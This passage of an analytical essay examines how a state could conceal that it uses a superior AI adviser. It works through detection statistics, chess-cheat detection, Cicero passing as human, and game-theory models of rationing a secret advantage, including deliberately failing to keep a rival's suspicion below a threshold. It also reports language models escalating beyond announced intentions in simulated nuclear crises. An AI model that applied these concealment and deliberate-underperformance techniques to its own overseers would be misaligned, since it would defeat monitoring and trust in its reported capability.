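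Mahnken points out that a state may want to provoke its rival into spending money badly. Watkins expected the American threat to keep Soviet attack submarines near home, guarding the missile submarines, so they could do less harm elsewhere. An advisory AI is unlikely to provoke such a convenient reaction, because a rival that spent more on AI would be buying something useful for its economy and armed forces as well as its diplomacy.

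Barry Posen of MIT, who challenged parts of the submarine strategy at the time, discussed its nuclear risks in an interview with Filipoff in *1980s Maritime Strategy Series*. A government losing its missile submarines in a conventional war may fear that it will soon be unable to retaliate against a nuclear attack. An advisory AI would not destroy a rival's weapons directly, but the rival might fear that the AI would find a way to make them useless, and might sabotage the AI before that happened.

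How the rival reacts may depend on the size of the lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, model states that can develop a powerful military technology faster by taking less care over safety. In their model, states compete less when they learn that they are far apart, but compete harder and take more risks when they learn that they are close. A holder that proved it was six months ahead might therefore speed up the race it had hoped to discourage. Proof of a lead of several years would be more likely to persuade rivals that they could not catch up, but it would also give them more reason to fear what the holder might do with that lead.

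## How many good decisions it takes to reveal an adviser

A holder that wants to keep its advisory AI secret needs to know how long it can keep succeeding before a rival notices, which can partly be calculated. A state that has begun to succeed more often is like a slightly weighted coin, whose bias shows only over a long series of tosses. The number of decisions needed to reveal the AI depends mostly on how much it improves them and how likely the rival already thought it was that the state had such an AI.

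### Spotting a higher success rate

Suppose a state's decisions normally succeed half the time and an advisory AI raises that to 60%. A rival that watches 153 comparable decisions could become suspicious if 87 or more succeed. A state without the AI would get that many by luck only about 5% of the time, while a state with it would do so about 80% of the time. Statisticians call this a one-sided 5% test with 80% power.

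The figure of 153 comes from a standard formula, in which p is the new success rate:

n = [(1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(p × (1 − p))) ÷ (p − 0.5)]²

An ordinary record is more than 1.645 standard deviations above its average only 5% of the time. The 0.842 adds the margin needed to catch the advised state 80% of the time. At a success rate of 60%, the two terms in the inner brackets are 0.8225 and 0.4125. Dividing their sum, 1.235, by 0.1 and squaring the result gives 152.5, so the rival needs 153 decisions.

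Halving the improvement roughly quadruples the number of decisions needed to detect it, because the formula squares the improvement. A rise to 55% takes 617 decisions to detect, while a rise to 80% takes about 15. The formula slightly underestimates numbers this small. By an exact count, the rival would need to observe 18 decisions, at least 13 of them successful.

### What the rival believed beforehand

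A rival that already half expects an advisory AI needs less evidence to be convinced, and Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a belief, shows how much less. If the AI would raise the success rate from 50% to 60%, each success multiplies the odds that the AI exists by 1.2 (0.6 ÷ 0.5), and each failure multiplies them by 0.8 (0.4 ÷ 0.5). Six successes and four failures therefore raise the odds by only about 22%.

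A rival that initially puts the chance of an AI adviser at 1% has odds of 1 to 99, so the evidence must multiply those odds by 99 to make them even. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Each decision adds an average of 0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8, or about 0.0201, so reaching the required total of ln 99, or about 4.595, takes about 228 decisions. A rival that starts at 30% needs a total of only ln(7/3), or about 0.847, which takes about 42 decisions.

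| New success rate | Decisions for the 5% test | Decisions to reach even odds from 1% | Decisions to reach even odds from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 917 | 169 |
| 60% | 153 | 228 | 42 |
| 80% | 15 | 24 | 4 |

The last two columns are averages, and individual results vary widely by chance. At a 60% success rate, a rival starting at 1% has roughly a one in eight chance of reaching even odds within 100 decisions, and about the same chance of needing more than 400. So a holder could not assume that staying below the average number of decisions is safe.

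A rival that put the chance of facing a superior adviser at 14%, as in the earlier illustration, would reach even odds after about 90 decisions. A rival that thought the source almost impossible, as German investigators thought continuous reading of Enigma was, would need about 457 decisions from a prior of one in 10,000. Even odds are an arbitrary threshold, though. A rival might act on less suspicion, a possibility Xiaoming Wang's work on secret information also considers, and going from 1% to 10% takes only about 119 decisions.

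These calculations compare an advisory AI only with luck. A spy in the rival's foreign ministry might also raise the holder's success rate to 60%. If the rival initially thought a spy was three times as likely as an AI, it would still think so after a thousand successes, because a spy and an AI would make those successes equally likely. A success rate can reveal that the holder has some hidden advantage, but the rival needs another kind of evidence to identify that advantage.

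### What the sums leave out

The rival would rarely know the holder's normal success rate. If it had to estimate that rate from earlier decisions, it would need about 305 decisions from before the change and 305 from after it to detect a rise from 50% to 60% with the same reliability.

A mistaken baseline could be worse than an uncertain one. Suppose a rich country with strong allies normally succeeds 55% of the time, but its rival thinks the figure is 50%. After 617 decisions, the rival would have an 80% chance of wrongly concluding that the country has an adviser, and further evidence would make the rival more confident.

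Success is also hard to score. It is clear whether a convoy arrived, but a treaty that looks successful for ten years can look like a mistake after twenty. If the rival's analysts scored one outcome in five wrongly, a true success rate of 60% would look like 56%, and the number of decisions needed to reveal the adviser would rise from 153 to 428.

Ten concessions in one negotiation tend to succeed or fail together, so the rival learns less from them than from ten separate negotiations. A government with an excellent adviser might also take on harder problems, so its success rate might not rise at all. Conditions can change too. In the Atlantic, extra aircraft and escorts made it hard to see how codebreaking affected the share of convoys that escaped. Most of these complications would delay detection, though some would also cause false alarms.

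### Frequent decisions and rare ones

A state that routes a convoy every day would make 153 decisions in about five months. One that makes three major decisions a year about wars and alliances would need 51 years, by which time its leaders and adviser would have changed many times.

Eight major decisions, perhaps the record of one long-serving government, would give the rival very little evidence. The rival would need to see at least seven succeed, because an ordinary state would have six or more successes about 14% of the time. An AI that raised the success rate to 60% would produce at least seven successes only 11% of the time. Even one that raised it to 80% would go undetected about half the time.

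Trading would be riskier for the holder. A state investment fund might make hundreds of trades a month, and anyone who could see them could calculate the profit or loss on each. Mazarr's small set of exercises suggested that strategy could also speed up, with AI strategists eventually exchanging dozens of moves a day. At 24 a day, a rival would see 153 in less than a week. But these would be moves in the same few contests, so the rival would learn less from them than from 153 moves in separate contests.

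A single large decision can still reveal a lot if it is strange enough. If a move is 100 times more likely from a state with an advisory AI than from one without, seeing it once would raise a rival's estimate that the state has such an AI from 1% to about 50%. That ratio is hard to judge because nobody has watched enough wars to know how often an unaided government would make the same move.

### How investigators catch computer help in chess

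Unlike people who study wars, chess investigators have millions of comparable decisions to examine. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist and leading expert on chess cheating, told the Los Angeles Times that ordinary smartphone software can beat any human player (*A top expert on chess cheating explains*, 2022). *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (Keren, 2026) reports that Chess.com closes about 100,000 accounts a month for breaking its fair-play rules.

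Turk and Polson (2026) explain Regan's method in *Chess Signatures of Play*. A chess engine, a program that evaluates positions, finds the best move in each position of a player's games. A statistical model estimates how likely someone of that player's skill is to play that move. Adding these probabilities gives the expected number of matches with the engine. The investigator subtracts this from the actual number and divides by the standard deviation to get a z-score. If a player had an even chance of matching the engine in each of 200 positions, the model would expect 100 matches with a standard deviation of about 7. A player with 128 matches would have a z-score of about 4, roughly the level at which investigators flag a player in practice.

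An honest player would do that well only about once in 30,000 times, but the odds that a player cheated also depend on how common cheating is. In his slides *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*, Regan suggests that between one in 5,000 and one in 10,000 players cheat in person. Dividing 30,000 by 10,000 gives odds of 3 to 1 that the player cheated, which he considers insufficient. Online, he puts the figure at between one in 50 and one in 100, and dividing by 100 gives odds of about 300 to 1 for the same performance. This shortcut assumes that a cheat would almost certainly perform that well.

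Less statistical evidence is needed when there is other evidence. Regan's later slides, *Cheating Detection and Player Estimation*, note that FIDE, the international chess federation, accepts a z-score of 2.50 when there is evidence of cheating at the venue. An honest player would reach that score about once in 160 times. Similarly, a rival government that had a leaked document could find a modest run of successes convincing evidence of an AI adviser.

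Regan also warns about the look-elsewhere effect, in which anyone who checks enough players will find some extraordinary performances by chance. A government that tracked 20 countries in five policy areas would have 100 records, and about five of them would fail a 5% test by luck. To keep the chance of any false alarm near 5%, it would need a much stricter test, which would raise the number of decisions required from 153 to about 424.

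Turk and Polson propose a test that investigators can update after every game without increasing the risk of a false alarm. In simulations, it detected 98% of blatant cheats within 60 games, typically after 14, but only 46% of players who took moderate help and almost none of those who cheated subtly. Turk and Polson predict how many games detection will take by dividing the evidence needed by the average evidence per game, as in the Bayesian calculation above. The threshold for an alarm is ln 100, or about 4.6, which is almost exactly the evidence needed to raise a rival's suspicion from 1% to even odds.

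They also examine when a player does well. Honest players tend to make worse moves as positions get harder, while a cheat who consults an engine in hard positions makes better ones. The cheat could play badly elsewhere to keep the overall z-score normal, but the pattern would remain. A rival could likewise check whether a government was doing unusually well on its hardest problems, if it could identify them.

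A cheat may need help with only a few moves. Keren made weakened chess engines play each other and let a far stronger engine choose a few of White's moves. One well-timed move raised White's average score from about 0.51 to 0.71 (a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5), and two raised it to 0.82. Five moves at random moments raised it to only 0.585. The weakened engines played at the level of a modest club player, so the gains for experts could differ. But if a few decisions bring most of the benefit, an investigator has few suspicious decisions to count.

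Statistics can also fail to settle a case. In 2022 Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, accused Hans Niemann of cheating more than he had admitted. Time reported that Regan found Niemann's recent play within the expected range for his rating but was not exonerating him. Chess.com concluded that Niemann had probably cheated in more than 100 online games. Niemann has acknowledged some past cheating but protested the allegations. Regan largely endorsed the Chess.com report, so a normal result on one set of games did not rule out cheating in others.

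### Choices that look unlike human ones

A rival may also notice that the holder makes choices that human strategists rarely make. Detecting the adviser this way could take far fewer decisions. It could also help the rival distinguish an AI from a spy, since human planners who receive a spy's information still think like humans.

In late December 2016, an anonymous account called Master began beating the world's best Go players online. It won 60 games in a week, though some reports counted one as a tie because the opponent's connection had failed. If Master had been no better than its opponents, the chance of 60 straight wins would have been about one in a billion billion. An observer who initially thought there was a 1% chance that Master was a near-unbeatable AI would have reached even odds after seven wins.

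Players had other clues. The account appeared suddenly and played about ten games a day with little rest. One British player called some of its moves "really new and surprising". Scientific American's *Secret Test of Google AI Bot Stops Top Go Players* reports that players suspected an AI but disagreed about which one. Some named DeepMind's AlphaGo, while many thought another team might have built the program, since Chinese and South Korean scientists had said they were trying to build one. On 4 January 2017 DeepMind confirmed that the program was a new version of AlphaGo.

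Master made no attempt to look human. Its games are also weaker evidence about style than they seem, because its results and playing schedule would have revealed it as an AI even if every move had been conventional.

The board game Diplomacy is closer to statecraft. Seven players each control a European power before the First World War, negotiate in private and then move at the same time. In 2022 Meta introduced Diplodocus, an AI for a version without negotiation. According to Markus Zijlstra, an expert player whose observations appear in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), it repeatedly found strategies that experienced players would usually avoid, often abandoning areas that people would consider vital and pushing into others that were easier to defend. A government that gave up a traditional stronghold for no obvious reason might stand out in the same way, although people make strange decisions too.

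Meta's other Diplomacy AI, Cicero, negotiated in ordinary English and passed as human. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues entered it in 40 online games in 2022 against 82 people who did not know they were playing an AI (*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*). Cicero's average score was 25.8%, more than double its opponents' 12.4%. No message during the games showed that anyone suspected it, and only one player mentioned a suspicion afterwards.

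Part of the explanation is that Meta had trained Cicero to stay close to human play. Its planning method weighed a move's expected value against a penalty for departing from what people would probably do. Meta did this to make Cicero a better ally, because an AI that learns only by playing against itself may develop habits that human partners can't work with. Negotiation rounds also lasted only five minutes, and Bakhtin and colleagues think the time pressure helped excuse Cicero's mistakes.

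The league also hid players' usernames during games, so opponents could not easily connect Cicero's results from one game to the next. A foreign ministry, by contrast, keeps files on its rivals for decades. Cicero's success is therefore good evidence that strong play can seem human in a single encounter, but weak evidence that it would still seem human over a long record.

Players were better at spotting an AI when they knew to look for one. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 games in which they told people that at least one opponent was a computer. Cicero won 20 of them. The researchers measured detection with an F-score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of bots a player found with the share of accusations that were right. The average rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 by the end, and they conclude that people can reliably,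 though not perfectly, identify Cicero.

That conclusion may be too strong. Cicero filled 99 of the 168 places, so a player who called every opponent a bot would have scored about 0.8 on the usual version of this measure. The warning itself may have accounted for much of the players' suspicion, as a higher prior would in the earlier calculation. Cicero's messages probably also helped give it away, since it sent about 205 per place, against 107 for each human. An advisory AI would not leave that clue if human diplomats put its advice into their own words.

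### Whether language models have a recognisable style

General-purpose language models are a better guide to a present-day advisory AI than programs built for one game. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) tested such models in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. They found persistent "strategic fingerprints" across nearly 32,000 decisions. Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents, OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this badly hurt their results, and Anthropic's Claude was the quickest to resume cooperating after a betrayal.

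In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) then had newer models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Claude, which had been forgiving in the first study, became what Payne calls a "calculating hawk". It usually did what it had announced when stakes were low, but went further than announced once a crisis turned nuclear. GPT-5.2 was so passive in crises without a deadline that it lost every one, but it won 75% of those with a deadline. In two of those wins, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's habit of restraint just before GPT-5.2 attacked.

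A rival that had learned to recognise GPT-5.2 in slow crises might therefore fail to recognise it in a fast one, and dangerously misjudge what it would do. However, none of the three models ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. A government that never made concessions might seem to be taking advice from such a model, but many human leaders are stubborn too, and in the simulations no person decided whether to act on the model's choice.

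The way people use a model can also change its style. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) compared several models in the prisoner's dilemma and found that the language of the prompt affected their strategies more than the choice of model did. Models prompted in Arabic were the most likely to betray unconditionally, while those prompted in English and Chinese tended to repeat a move that had worked and change one that had not. A rival that tested a public model in its own language might therefore learn the wrong fingerprint.

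*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) uses repeated games of rock-paper-scissors to build programs that predict a player's next move from earlier rounds. Researchers can then compare the program that best predicts people's moves with the one that best predicts a language model's. The method requires many repetitions of the same choice, which are rare in diplomacy.

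Evidence from chess suggests that learning an individual's style can take a lot of data. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) describes earlier work that adapted a general model of human play to 400 individual players. The adapted models predicted a player's moves better than the general model only when they had about 5,000 of that player's games, and 1,000 were too few. Telling an AI from a human may be easier than telling one human from another, but no government makes 5,000 comparable strategic decisions.

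An AI may also have no obvious style. In *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026), 12 skilled chess players could not reliably tell a program called LLAMIA from a human opponent, although its makers had not trained it on human moves. It blundered under time pressure, as people do. The players did much better than chance at detecting a related version that worked from verbal summaries. With only 12 players the result is tentative, but it suggests that whether a skilled AI has an unusual style depends on how developers build it.

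### Why games may mislead

A chess investigator has an engine as strong as the cheat's. *How to Catch a Chess Cheater*, a magazine profile of Regan, says the engine must play "just about as well as God". A rival that lags behind in AI has no comparably strong model with which to judge the holder's decisions. Its best model might rate the holder's best decision as a mistake, just as a chess player who looks three moves ahead misjudges a trap that closes on the fourth.

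*Chess, Chance and Conspiracy* (2007) shows that a program can sometimes be useful for assessing play stronger than its own. It used the chess program Fritz to compare the moves inside an unusual streak with those outside it. Fritz did not have to be infallible or stronger than the play it was assessing, as long as it recognised strong moves consistently and treated both groups alike. A lagging rival could similarly use its own AI to compare the holder's decisions before and after the date when it suspected the advice began.

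This would work if most of the improvement came from avoiding ordinary errors, which a weaker AI can recognise, but would work badly if it came from ideas beyond that AI's ability. Even then, a series of apparent mistakes that kept turning out well would be suspicious.

Chess also gives the investigator a clear standard of normal play. FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024) presume cheating when a player's z-score, which compares their play with what someone of similar rating would achieve fairly, passes an official threshold. Countries have no such rating. Chess investigators can also see the whole board, so they know exactly what the player knew. A rival studying the holder's treaties would lack the holder's secret intelligence, and a decision that looked brilliant might have been easy for anyone with that intelligence.

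However, the rival may get better at judging the holder's decisions over time. If its best model is only five or six months behind, it could soon have one as good as the AI that advised the holder, and could use it to re-examine old decisions, which would still be on record and which the holder could no longer change. For a fair comparison, the rival would have to reconstruct what the holder knew when it made each decision and keep the model from using information about later events. Without the holder's files, it could reconstruct that knowledge only roughly, but it might come close for decisions based mostly on public facts.

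## How much of the advantage to use, and when

A holder that knows roughly how many good decisions would expose its advisory AI still has to choose which decisions to use the AI on. Theorists have studied similar choices for codebreakers, hackers and insider traders. None of that work is about AI advice, so applying its models here is an inference throughout.

### Waiting for high stakes

The rule in Axelrod's 1979 model is to use a secret resource only when the stakes reach a set threshold. He illustrates it with a die, and his published values fit a game in which each turn's roll sets the stakes. A player who waits loses the number rolled in dollars, while a player who uses the secret wins twice that amount and ends the game.

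Using the secret on the first roll wins $7 on average. Waiting for a 3 or higher raises the average to $8.25, because the winning roll averages 4.5 and pays $9, while the low rolls before it cost only about 75 cents. Waiting for a 6 loses $3 on average, because the player usually loses money on several rolls first.

The stakes depend on both the importance of the event and how useful the resource is in it. A source that reports on enemy tanks is worth little in an air battle, even an important one. Axelrod also assumes that the decision to use the resource does not affect the stakes. He proved that a threshold is the best rule under his assumptions, though not always in a wider class of models in which one situation influences the next.

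The British reasoned similarly in 1943 when, to save Ultra for protecting convoys, they opposed attacking the U-boat tankers.

A country that follows this rule will look ordinary in its routine dealings. Axelrod warns that leaders may be most overconfident about predicting an opponent when the stakes become large, because that is when the opponent will use whatever it has been saving. A rival could therefore examine hundreds of the country's minor decisions, find nothing unusual, and then be outwitted in the most important negotiation. Axelrod suggests that countries can reduce this danger by dividing a treaty into stages of roughly equal importance, so that no single stage is worth losing a secret source.

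### Stealth and persistence

Many sources survive being used, at least for a while. Axelrod and Iliev, in *Timing of cyber conflict* (2014), adapted the earlier model to cyber weapons, which attack a flaw in a target's software and may work until someone repairs it. Their model has these parts:

- s is the stakes today, and T is the threshold at which the owner acts.
- Pr(s ≥ T) is the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given period, such as a year.
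- G(T) is the average gain when the owner acts.
- S is stealth, the chance that the resource will still work next period if its owner uses it now.
- P is persistence, the chance that it will still work next period if its owner leaves it alone.
- w is the discount factor, the value today of one unit of gain next period.
- V is the total value of the resource, now and in the future.

The owner either acts, gaining G(T) and keeping the resource with probability S, or waits and keeps it with probability P:

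V = Pr(s ≥ T) × (G(T) + wSV) + (1 − Pr(s ≥ T)) × wPV

Solving for V gives:

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) ÷ [1 − wP + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S)]

Suppose the stakes are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, w is 0.9, persistence is 0.8 and stealth is 0.4. An owner that acts only when the stakes are 3 or more will act two-thirds of the time and gain an average of 4.5 each time it acts, so the top of the fraction is 3. The bottom is 0.28 + 0.24, or 0.52, which makes the resource worth about 5.77. Acting every time would make it worth 5.47, and acting only on a 6 would make it worth 2.94.

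The equation also shows why the best threshold changes with stealth and persistence. Acting gains s today and leaves a resource worth wSV, while waiting leaves one worth wPV. Acting is therefore worthwhile when s is at least w(P − S)V, which here is about 2.1. Higher stealth shrinks the gap between P and S, so smaller gains justify the risk. If stealth rose to 0.8, equal to persistence, using the resource would not make it less likely to survive, and the owner should use it every time. Higher persistence widens the gap because the resource is more likely to survive if the owner waits, so acting requires a larger gain. When Axelrod and Iliev kept stealth at half of persistence, the best threshold rose from 1 at a persistence of 0.1 to 4 at a persistence of 1.

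Rare, very important events are another reason to wait. If the six possible stakes were 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the owner in the worked example should wait for stakes of at least 8, which means acting half the time instead of two-thirds. Axelrod and Iliev advise using the resource as soon and for as long as possible when every opportunity is worth about the same, as it is for a criminal with stolen credit card numbers.

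Axelrod and Iliev think China broke the rule in 2010. After a Chinese trawler collided with a Japanese patrol ship, Japan detained the captain, and China abruptly stopped exporting rare earths, materials that electronics and car makers need. China controlled 97% of the world's exports. Japan released the captain within three days, but Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere. China's hold on the market had high persistence, since other countries had been content to buy cheaply from it, and very low stealth. Axelrod and Iliev argue that China should have saved this advantage for a more important dispute.

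### Counting the losses

Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, object that "stakes" is too vague to guide anyone, because every situation seems high-stakes in a tense political climate. They also complain that the equation treats each period's stakes as unrelated to the previous period's and leaves out the harm that can follow discovery. An academic writing on a University of Kent blog similarly complains that the model requires people to guess probabilities and "measure some unmeasurables".

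The complaint about measurement is more serious for advice than for software. Axelrod and Iliev could at least cite studies showing that attacks using unknown flaws lasted 312 days on average, and that others independently rediscovered only 3 to 5% of certain browser flaws within three years. Nobody has comparable figures for how long governments' secret advisers stay secret.

Paulson and Griffin's own model subtracts losses from gains. When both stay constant or change at a steady rate, they find that the owner should use the weapon at once or never. Suppose the owner gains 5 in each period the weapon stays hidden and loses 2 in each period after its discovery, with a discount factor of 0.9. With stealth of 0.8, the weapon's total value is 5, so the owner should use it at once. With stealth of 0.4, the value falls to about −9, and the owner should never use it.

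That answer is all-or-nothing because steady gains give the owner no emergency to wait for. When Paulson and Griffin let the gains rise and fall at random, the best time to act varied widely. Their point about losses still matters for an advisory AI, whose holder might face sabotage or a rival that rejects all its offers. In the worked example, adding a one-off loss of 10 if using the resource exposes it would raise the best threshold from 3 to 5. A holder that feared a missile strike on its data centres would have to set the loss much higher.

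### Keeping suspicion below a limit

In these models, exposure happens by chance, whereas in Wang's model it depends on the holder's record. In each period the holder can guess what its rival is about to do, and its secret information lets it choose whether to be right. A correct guess is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. A success next period is worth δ today, where δ is the discount factor.

The rival thinks that the holder has some unknown probability p of guessing correctly. It starts with a Beta(α, β) prior, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a success rate, in which α and β work like successes and failures already on record. After x successes and y failures, the rival's estimate of p is:

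(α + x) ÷ (α + β + x + y)

Once this estimate rises above a limit, c, the rival breaks off contact for good.

With α = 1, β = 3 and c = ½, the rival's estimate starts at 1/4. One success raises it to 2/5 and a second to 3/6, which equals the limit. A third would raise it above the limit, to 4/7, and end the game.

The holder can take that third success, worth 1, after which the rival breaks off. Or it can fail on purpose, which lowers the estimate to 3/7, and then take two successes before the rival breaks off. The two successes are worth δ + δ², which is more than 1 when δ is above about 0.618. A holder that patient will face the same choice after its next success and fail on purpose again, so it will alternate between failure and success forever. With δ at 0.9, the whole sequence is worth about 5.7, compared with 2.7 for three quick successes.

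A more suspicious rival is harder to exploit. If c is ¼ and the prior is the same, the first success ends the game. The holder has to fail three times before each success that it wants to survive, so waiting is worthwhile only if δ³ + δ⁴ is more than 1, which means δ must be above about 0.819. A holder patient enough to wait uses one in every four chances. In both cases, its long-run success rate equals the rival's limit.

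Some holders of intermediate patience will fail deliberately at first, then use their advantage until the game ends. Suppose α is 1, β is 5 and c is ¼. A holder whose δ is between 0.618 and 0.819 does best to fail once, then succeed twice and let the game end. Because the rival starts with doubts, the first deliberate failure is enough to allow an extra success, which would usually take three failures.

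Wang points out a major weakness in the model, which is that the rival counts successes but never considers whether the holder is managing its record. Repeated failures followed by a success would probably attract attention, because guessing would rarely produce such a regular pattern. If each guess had an even chance of success, 20 results in a row would alternate perfectly only about once in 500,000 times. A holder would therefore have to vary the timing of its failures as well as their number. Wang sketched a version with a more thoughtful rival, in which both sides act partly at random, but did not solve it. That version is based on a laboratory experiment by Natalie Lee.

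The model probably exaggerates how much the holder of an advisory AI loses by rationing its advice. A government that ignores the AI still has its own staff, who will often be right. Suppose the staff succeed half the time, the AI's advice succeeds 80% of the time, and the rival breaks off if the holder succeeds more than 60% of the time. The holder could follow the advice on a third of its decisions and average 60%, though a lucky run could still push it over the limit. If the AI's advice succeeded only 60% of the time, the holder could follow it on every decision against this rival, with the same risk of a lucky run.

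The holder could also choose which third to succeed on. Wang suggests letting the rewards vary, in which case it can be sensible to fail when the reward is small, even if another success would be safe. This combines well with Axelrod's threshold, because the holder would succeed where success was worth most.

### A rival that reasons backwards

Unlike Wang's rival, the one in Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler's theory is intelligent. The two mathematicians developed the theory in the 1960s in reports for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Sandomirskiy, 2015, *On Repeated Zero-Sum Games with Incomplete Information and Asymptotically Bounded Values*). They wanted to understand repeated disarmament talks between the United States and the Soviet Union, in which each move could reveal something the other side would use later.

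In the basic model, one of several games is picked at random, and only one player learns which. The two players then play that game many times. The uninformed player sees the other's moves but not the payoffs, and knows how an informed player would behave in each game. It can therefore infer from the moves which game was picked.

*Information Spillover in Multiple Zero-Sum Games* (Pahl, 2023) gives an example small enough to solve by hand, retold here as a story about fishing. Only one of two fishing grounds has fish this season, and only the holder knows which. Each day the holder chooses a ground for its boat and the rival chooses one for its patrol. If the boat is at the ground with fish and the patrol is at the other, the holder gains 1 and the rival loses 1. Otherwise neither gains or loses anything. The rival sees where the boat goes but not what it catches.

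If the holder sends its boat straight to the fish, it gains half a point on average on the first day, because the rival can only guess where to patrol. But the rival then knows where the fish are and guards that ground for the rest of the season, so the holder gains nothing more. If the holder instead ignores its knowledge and picks a ground at random, it gains an average of a quarter of a point every day. Picking at random is ahead by the third day, and after 100 days it has earned 25 points, compared with half a point for going straight to the fish. In a long enough season, no partial use of the secret can raise the daily average above a quarter of a point.

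In other games, the holder does better by revealing something. Aumann and Maschler showed how to tell which kind of game is being played. For each belief the rival might hold, they calculated what the holder would earn per round if it ignored its secret from then on. The holder's moves can push the rival's belief up or down, but the possible new beliefs must average out to the old one. The holder gains by revealing part of the secret if its average earnings at the new beliefs exceed its earnings at the old one.

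In the fishing game, the holder earns 1/4 a day while the rival thinks the odds are even. If the holder's moves left the rival 75% sure of one ground or the other, the holder would earn only 3/16 a day, so it should reveal nothing. Pahl pairs this with another game in which the holder earns 1 per round if the rival is 75% sure, but nothing if the rival is completely unsure or certain. In this second game, the rival has a response that protects it only while it knows nothing. The holder should open with a move that is three times as likely in one situation as in the other, which makes the rival 75% sure, and then reveal no more.

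A reasoning rival also limits the total a player can gain from a secret. Sandomirskiy studied games in which neither side would have an advantage without the secret, so all the informed player's gains come from what it knows. In standard games with a limited choice of moves, those gains grow at most in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds. Playing four times as many rounds only about doubles the maximum gain, because each use of the secret reveals some of it to the rival.

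The total gain can be smaller still if the holder cannot use its secret in small amounts. Sandomirskiy's example is a trader who knows what an asset is worth. If the trader can adjust prices by tiny fractions, each trade reveals little and the profits keep growing. But when prices can move only by a whole currency unit, every profitable trade reveals a lot, and the total profit never exceeds a fixed limit, however long trading continues. By analogy, a government could hide its use of AI advice more easily when adjusting the details of a hundred trade offers than when deciding whether to join an alliance.

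Wang's patient holder can exploit its rival at a steady rate forever, while in Sandomirskiy's games the gain from each new use shrinks towards zero. The results differ mainly because Wang's rival only counts successes, while Sandomirskiy's reasons perfectly. Real governments probably fall somewhere in between. German investigators saw evidence that should have led them to conclude that their cipher was broken, but they found other explanations. A holder that always assumed its rival reasoned perfectly would therefore waste much of its advantage, but one that assumed its rival only counted successes would be taking a large risk.

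The fishing game is a better model for a particular finding, such as the negotiators' habit of giving way before a deadline, than for the AI's general judgement, because in the game a rival that learns where the fish are knows exactly where to patrol.

Suspicion can also fade. *Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2019) examines games in which only one player knows the current situation, which changes over time. While the informed player reveals nothing, the rival's belief moves back towards the long-run average. Suppose a rival is 90% sure that the holder has the better AI, but thinks there is a 20% chance each year that the lead changes hands. Without new evidence, its confidence would fall to 74% after one year and 64% after two. A holder that had attracted attention might therefore gain from a quiet period, provided its lead lasted long enough for it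 to benefit afterwards.

### When other rivals are watching

A state usually deals with several rivals at once, and each can watch how it treats the others. In Pahl's example, the United States is negotiating with Russia and Iran. It might want to hide the exact size of its arsenal from Russia but reveal it to Iran so that it can bargain from a stronger position.

Combining Pahl's two games shows how the best strategy against one rival can reduce the holder's gain against another. In the combined case, the holder plays the fishing game against one rival and the second game against another, and the same secret determines both. Its best strategy in the second game leaves that rival 75% sure of one situation or the other, and the rival is wrong a quarter of the time. But the first rival sees the same opening move and becomes 75% sure too, so the holder's daily gain from fishing drops by a quarter,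 from 1/4 to 3/16.

The holder can sometimes avoid this loss. Pahl proves that under certain conditions the players can settle on a sequence of moves that reveals nothing and still gives the holder everything it could have earned from each rival separately. The threat of punishment deters anyone from departing from it. Pahl also gives a case in which no such arrangement can recover the full amount. Hostile governments may struggle to settle on such a sequence even where one exists.

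Spillover is likely to be severe for an advisory AI, because the same system would help the holder against everyone. Other countries would also learn from a demonstration that impressed one of them. Rivals could also combine their records. By the earlier calculation, it takes about 153 comparable decisions to notice that a success rate has risen from 50% to 60%. Three rivals that had each seen a different set of 51 would have enough between them. A holder that limited its successes against each rival separately would then be using the AI too often to avoid detection.

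### How long the lead lasts

A short lead lowers persistence, which favours using the AI now. If using the AI reveals it, stealth is low, which favours waiting. Axelrod and Iliev's equation shows which consideration is stronger. The table applies it to illustrative cases, with a discount factor of 0.9 and periods of one year.

| The holder's position | Persistence | Stealth | Threshold if stakes run 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | Threshold if stakes run 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 |
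|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long lead, use reveals little | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2 | 4 |
| Long lead, use reveals a lot | 0.9 | 0.2 | 4 | 16 |
| Short lead, use reveals nothing | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Short lead, first use ends it | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

A holder with a short lead should use the AI's advice for almost any decision, even if the first use were certain to end the advantage, because the advantage would probably be gone by the following year anyway. The risk of exposure matters when the holder would otherwise keep its lead for years. If that risk is high, the holder should save the AI for the most important half of its decisions, or the most important third if a few decisions matter far more than the rest.

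The holder can easily misjudge which case applies. If the best American models are five or six months ahead of the best Chinese ones, as the earlier rough estimate suggests, a rival may match today's model within half a year. But by then the holder may have a better one. If both sides improve at the same pace, the lead could last for years even though each model is superior only briefly.

The right threshold depends on what the holder would lose through exposure. If rivals would only learn to match a model the holder is about to replace, the holder has little reason to save it. If exposure would make rivals work harder and close the gap permanently, the holder risks its whole lead, and the second row of the table applies. The evidence on whether a convinced rival would speed up is mixed, so a holder could reasonably disagree with its advisers about which row applies.

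How often the holder makes decisions also matters. Axelrod notes that important events are rare in peacetime, so a source with a constant yearly risk of being lost is more likely to be lost before the next one. Its owner then has less reason to save it. Axelrod adds that the owner may want to use it in peacetime to influence the other side's military spending.

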